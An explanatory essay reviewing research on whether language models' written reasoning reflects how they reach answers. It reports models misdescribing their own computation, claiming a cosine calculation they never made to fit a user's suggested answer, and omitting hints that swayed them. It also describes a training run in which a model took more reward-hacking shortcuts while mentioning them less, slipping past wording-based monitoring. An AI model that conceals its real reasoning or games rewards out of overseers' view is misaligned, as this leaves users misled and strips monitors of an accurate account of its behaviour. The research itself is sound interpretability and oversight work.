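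The model added 36 and 59 to get 95 by combining the results of two parallel paths. One path estimated the size of the sum, with a feature for adding a number near 36 to one near 60 leading to a feature for a sum near 92. The other found the last digit, with a feature for adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9 leading to a feature for a sum ending in 5.

The researchers then asked the model how it had got the answer. It replied that it had added the ones, carried the 1 and added the tens, which is the method taught in school. This was partly right, since the model did combine the 6 and the 9 to get the last digit. But the tracing showed that it had used a rough estimate instead of carrying the 1, and the reply didn't mention the estimate.

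Lindsey and colleagues attribute the mismatch to the model learning the two skills separately. It learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training text, and it learned to add because training adjusted its weights until the sums came out right. Nothing in that process connected the weights to the explanation. *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* offers independent support for the claim that the model adds by an unusual method. It identifies neurons that each apply a simple rule to certain patterns of numbers, and suggests that language models do arithmetic by combining many such rules.

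In a second case, the model had to multiply the cosine of 23,423 by 5, which it could not easily do, and the user said they had got 4. The model wrote that the cosine was about 0.8, as if it had calculated it. According to the tracing, it had divided 4 by 5. When the researchers suggested other answers, the model's reasoning consistently arrived at those. On an easier problem, which used the square root of 64, the model got the right answer whatever the user suggested.

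Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) adds that the model sometimes claims to have calculated such a cosine even when the user gives no hint. The paper reports finding no trace of a calculation, though the method used could have missed one.

These cases show that a model can misdescribe its own computation, but not how often it does. Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying insight from their method on only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they chose their examples from those.

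### Biased prompts and unmentioned hints

Tracing takes hours even for a short prompt. A faster test is to add something to the prompt that changes the model's answer and then check whether the explanation mentions the addition.

In 2023, Turpin and others tested GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 on a set of difficult reasoning tasks. In one version, they reordered the options in the prompt's example questions so that the right answer was always in the same position. As Barez and colleagues recount, the models then often chose the option in that position even when it was wrong, and accuracy fell by as much as 36%. Their explanations gave detailed arguments for the wrong answers and never mentioned the pattern.

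Those models wrote out their reasoning only because the prompt asked for it. In 2025, Anthropic tested two models trained to reason at length, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, with six kinds of hint. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, reports that when a hint had changed the answer, Claude acknowledged it in its reasoning 25% of the time and DeepSeek 39%. The reasoning that left out the hint tended to be longer, so lack of space can't explain the omissions.

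Young repeated the test on 12 reasoning models whose weights anyone can download:

1. Each model answered 498 multiple-choice questions without a hint.
2. It answered them again with each kind of hint, which always pointed to the same wrong option.
3. If the model switched to that option, Young counted the hint as having influenced the answer.
4. Claude Sonnet 4 then judged whether the model's reasoning acknowledged relying on the hint.

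The table leaves out the sixth kind of hint, which reordered the options and rarely changed an answer.

| What the hint told the model | Influenced answers | Acknowledged in the reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| It had chosen this option in an earlier conversation | 650 | 35.5% |
| A Stanford professor believes this is the answer | 2,034 | 53.9% |
| A tag in the question's data gives this as the answer | 1,531 | 69.9% |
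| The automatic grader expects this answer | 2,829 | 77.7% |
| Someone got this answer from the key without authorisation | 3,232 | 79.4% |

The overall rate was 69.7%, and individual models ranged from 39.7% for one ByteDance model to 89.9% for a newer DeepSeek model. Larger models did not clearly do better. Models disclosed hints that involved breaking rules most often and hints that involved social pressure least often. Young also cites a study of DeepSeek-R1 on logic puzzles, in which the model reported 94.6% of harmful hints but fewer than 2% of helpful ones.

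DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 74.8% of the hints that influenced it in Young's test, nearly twice the rate in Anthropic's test. Young's hints were more explicit, the model may have changed between the tests, and the judges used different criteria. Criteria can change the rate substantially: for the hint that gave a professor's view, one method gave 53.9% and a second, which mostly looked for key phrases, gave 97.3%. A search for the word "professor" would count a response that mentions the professor's view but presents the answer as the model's own work, even though that response tells the reader little about what decided the answer. Young had no human labels to show which method was more accurate.

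By a rough keyword count, 87.5% of the reasoning texts mentioned the hint, but only 28.6% of the final answers shown to users did. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93.0% and zero. Young (2026), in *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, found that in 11.8% of 10,506 cases where a model followed a misleading hint, neither the reasoning nor the final answer acknowledged it.

When a model writes about a hint in its reasoning but leaves it out of its answer, limited access to its own computation can't explain the omission. The model may be keeping the answer short. But *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026) describes models that also failed to disclose reasons planted in their reasoning, such as a note to avoid mentioning Einstein because pseudo-scientific groups had co-opted his name.

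### Training that hid the shortcuts

Google's October 2026 safety report on Gemini 4 Argon, quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), describes a small training run that put direct pressure on a model's written reasoning and made it less informative. The run was not part of any production model. Google tracked reward hacking, in which a model takes a shortcut to earn the reward without doing the task properly, and whether the reasoning mentioned it.

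During training, words related to hacking became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, and the share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. But signs of shortcuts in its solutions became 26% more common, so the model was probably taking more shortcuts while writing about them less.

The 61% fall was in vocabulary, while the share of shortcuts that the model mentioned fell much less, from 88.8% to 63.6%. Someone who monitored only the wording would have concluded that the model was taking far fewer shortcuts.

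In a comparable run, after Google had removed the reasoning from view, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant. The pressure on the reasoning therefore probably caused the change, although the evidence comes from one small run. Of the results in these studies, this one best supports the premise that training can reward reasoning for how it looks.

But removing that pressure does not guarantee openness. Young reports that in Anthropic's 2025 study, reinforcement learning taught models to exploit hints for reward, but the models mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time.

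### The case for reading the reasoning

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, object that an explanation that leaves out a hint may be incomplete but still accurate in what it does say. A network's computation involves many components at once, so any account of it in sentences has to omit something.

The researchers first reproduced the usual result with three small models. In every setting, at least 80% of the explanations failed to mention a hint that had changed the answer. Another test replaced each of the same explanations with three dots to see whether the answer changed. In many settings it changed in more than 20% of cases, and in one setting in 60%, so the model had been using what it wrote. But the test also supports the sceptics' view, because in most settings the majority of answers stayed the same without any reasoning.

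Zaman and Srivastava also had the models answer each question many times and measured the chance that at least one of $k$ explanations would mention the hint. If $c$ of $n$ explanations mention it, that chance is

$$1 - \binom{n-c}{k} \Big/ \binom{n}{k}$$

When one Gemma model was given the professor hint and wrote 16 explanations, the chance that at least one mentioned the hint was close to 90%. The researchers take this as a sign that the model can report the hint but often leaves it out. Generating more explanations hardly raised the chance when the hint was a data tag or a pattern of black squares.

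This measure is lenient because it counts a mention in any of 16 explanations, while a user normally reads only one. If each explanation had a 13% chance of mentioning the hint, there would be about a 90% chance that at least one of the 16 did. Zaman and Srivastava are right that an explanation can omit a hint without being false. But the omission can still mislead users about why the model gave its answer, just as a referee who gives only true reasons for a decision misleads people by leaving out a bribe.

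The argument for trusting written reasoning is stronger when the model can't do the task without it. In a long calculation, the model has to write down intermediate results and read them back, so the text is part of the process that produces the answer. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites two 2025 studies that found reasoning tends to be faithful under these conditions. *One Faithful Pass Over the Cuckoo's Nest* describes similar research in which the written steps influenced the answer more when problems needed more computation and when models had been trained to reason.

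This may explain part of the poor results in the hint tests. A model can copy a suggested option without any working, so it doesn't need the reasoning it writes. A model may also keep writing long after it has reached its answer to an easy question, as *Legibility is Not Interpretability* notes, citing another study.

A model may need its written reasoning to reach an answer, but some of the lines can still be wrong. Barez and colleagues describe a model that calculates the longest side of a triangle as 16, then uses the correct length, 13, in the next step without comment. In the earlier experiment with planted errors, models often reached the right answer without mentioning the error. A reader who followed the written steps literally would get a different result.

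### Checking an explanation by experiment

A model's stated reason implies a prediction about its behaviour. If a model says it recommended a flat because of the low rent, then raising the rent in the prompt should change the recommendation. *Position* (2026) turns this into a formal test, in which researchers alter the factor the model described as decisive in its reasoning and check whether its behaviour changes as predicted.

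Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, automated such experiments for surprising behaviour in ordinary conversations. In one case, Google's Gemma-3-27B was asked to explain a program containing a function that returns a random whole number. Its explanation gave the function's range as 2 to 9, when the real range was 2 to 11. An investigating model identified the names of the function's two inputs, "max" and "min", as a possible cause, since they suggest a range. The error appeared in 26 of 30 responses with those names, but in only one after the investigating model renamed the inputs "a" and "b".

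In another case, a model turned a light comedy into a story of psychological decline because the prompt included the phrase "hooked on being accepted". The story stayed a comedy when "love" replaced "hooked on". Few readers would have guessed this cause, but this kind of investigation costs only one or two dollars.

Such experiments identify what in the prompt made a difference, but not how the network used it. Karvonen and colleagues tested whether three tools that read a network's internal activity could help another model predict the effect of an edit to the prompt. None did better than reading the conversation alone. The tools usually detected both the relevant concept and the behaviour, but their outputs almost never linked the two as cause and effect. This doesn't undermine the arithmetic study, in which researchers changed features and observed the results, because Karvonen and colleagues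 allowed their predictors only to read the activity.

Training models on the outcomes of these experiments made them considerably more accurate at judging whether a given edit would change their own behaviour, even for kinds of prompts not in the training data. Training them to explain their behaviour in their own words had mixed results.

### What a citation, a reason and a stated confidence are worth

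A citation helps the reader find a source, but it is poor evidence for the claim until someone checks that source, because models can cite works that don't exist, or real ones that don't support the claim. Once a reader has found the supporting passage, the claim is as reliable as the source, regardless of whether the model used the source to produce the claim or found it afterwards.

A stated reason can be useful as an argument even if it poorly describes what the model did. When GPT-4 wrote that 9677 equals 13 × 745, anyone could multiply the numbers and see that the argument failed. A valid proof supports its conclusion equally well no matter how the model arrived at it.

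A model's stated reason deserves more trust as a report on the model itself if the task required written working or if someone has tested the reason by changing the prompt. Acknowledging an influence is also more informative than not mentioning one. Suppose there is a 50% chance that a hint swayed an answer, and that models never report an influence that wasn't there. If they acknowledge real influence 25% of the time, as Claude 3.7 Sonnet did, no mention of the hint lowers the chance only to 43%. At the average rate in Young's test, the chance falls to 23%.

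The faithfulness of an explanation is also a poor guide to whether the answer is right. *Reasoning in Two Dimensions* (2026) found that models' probabilities were consistently more uncertain when their answers did not follow faithfully from their reasoning, with correlations between unfaithfulness and uncertainty from 0.33 to 0.80. But unfaithfulness had no consistent relationship with whether the answers were correct.

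A stated confidence is harder to check than a citation or an argument, because it takes many answers to show whether "80% sure" is accurate. The four leading models in the SimpleQA case study answered too often even when the question stated a heavy penalty for errors, so it would be unwise to take a model's stated confidence at face value. Mielke and colleagues' experiment suggests that developers can make a model's wording better reflect how often it is right. A user would still want to see the model's record on similar questions, since good calibration on quiz questions may not carry over to drug doses or court cases.
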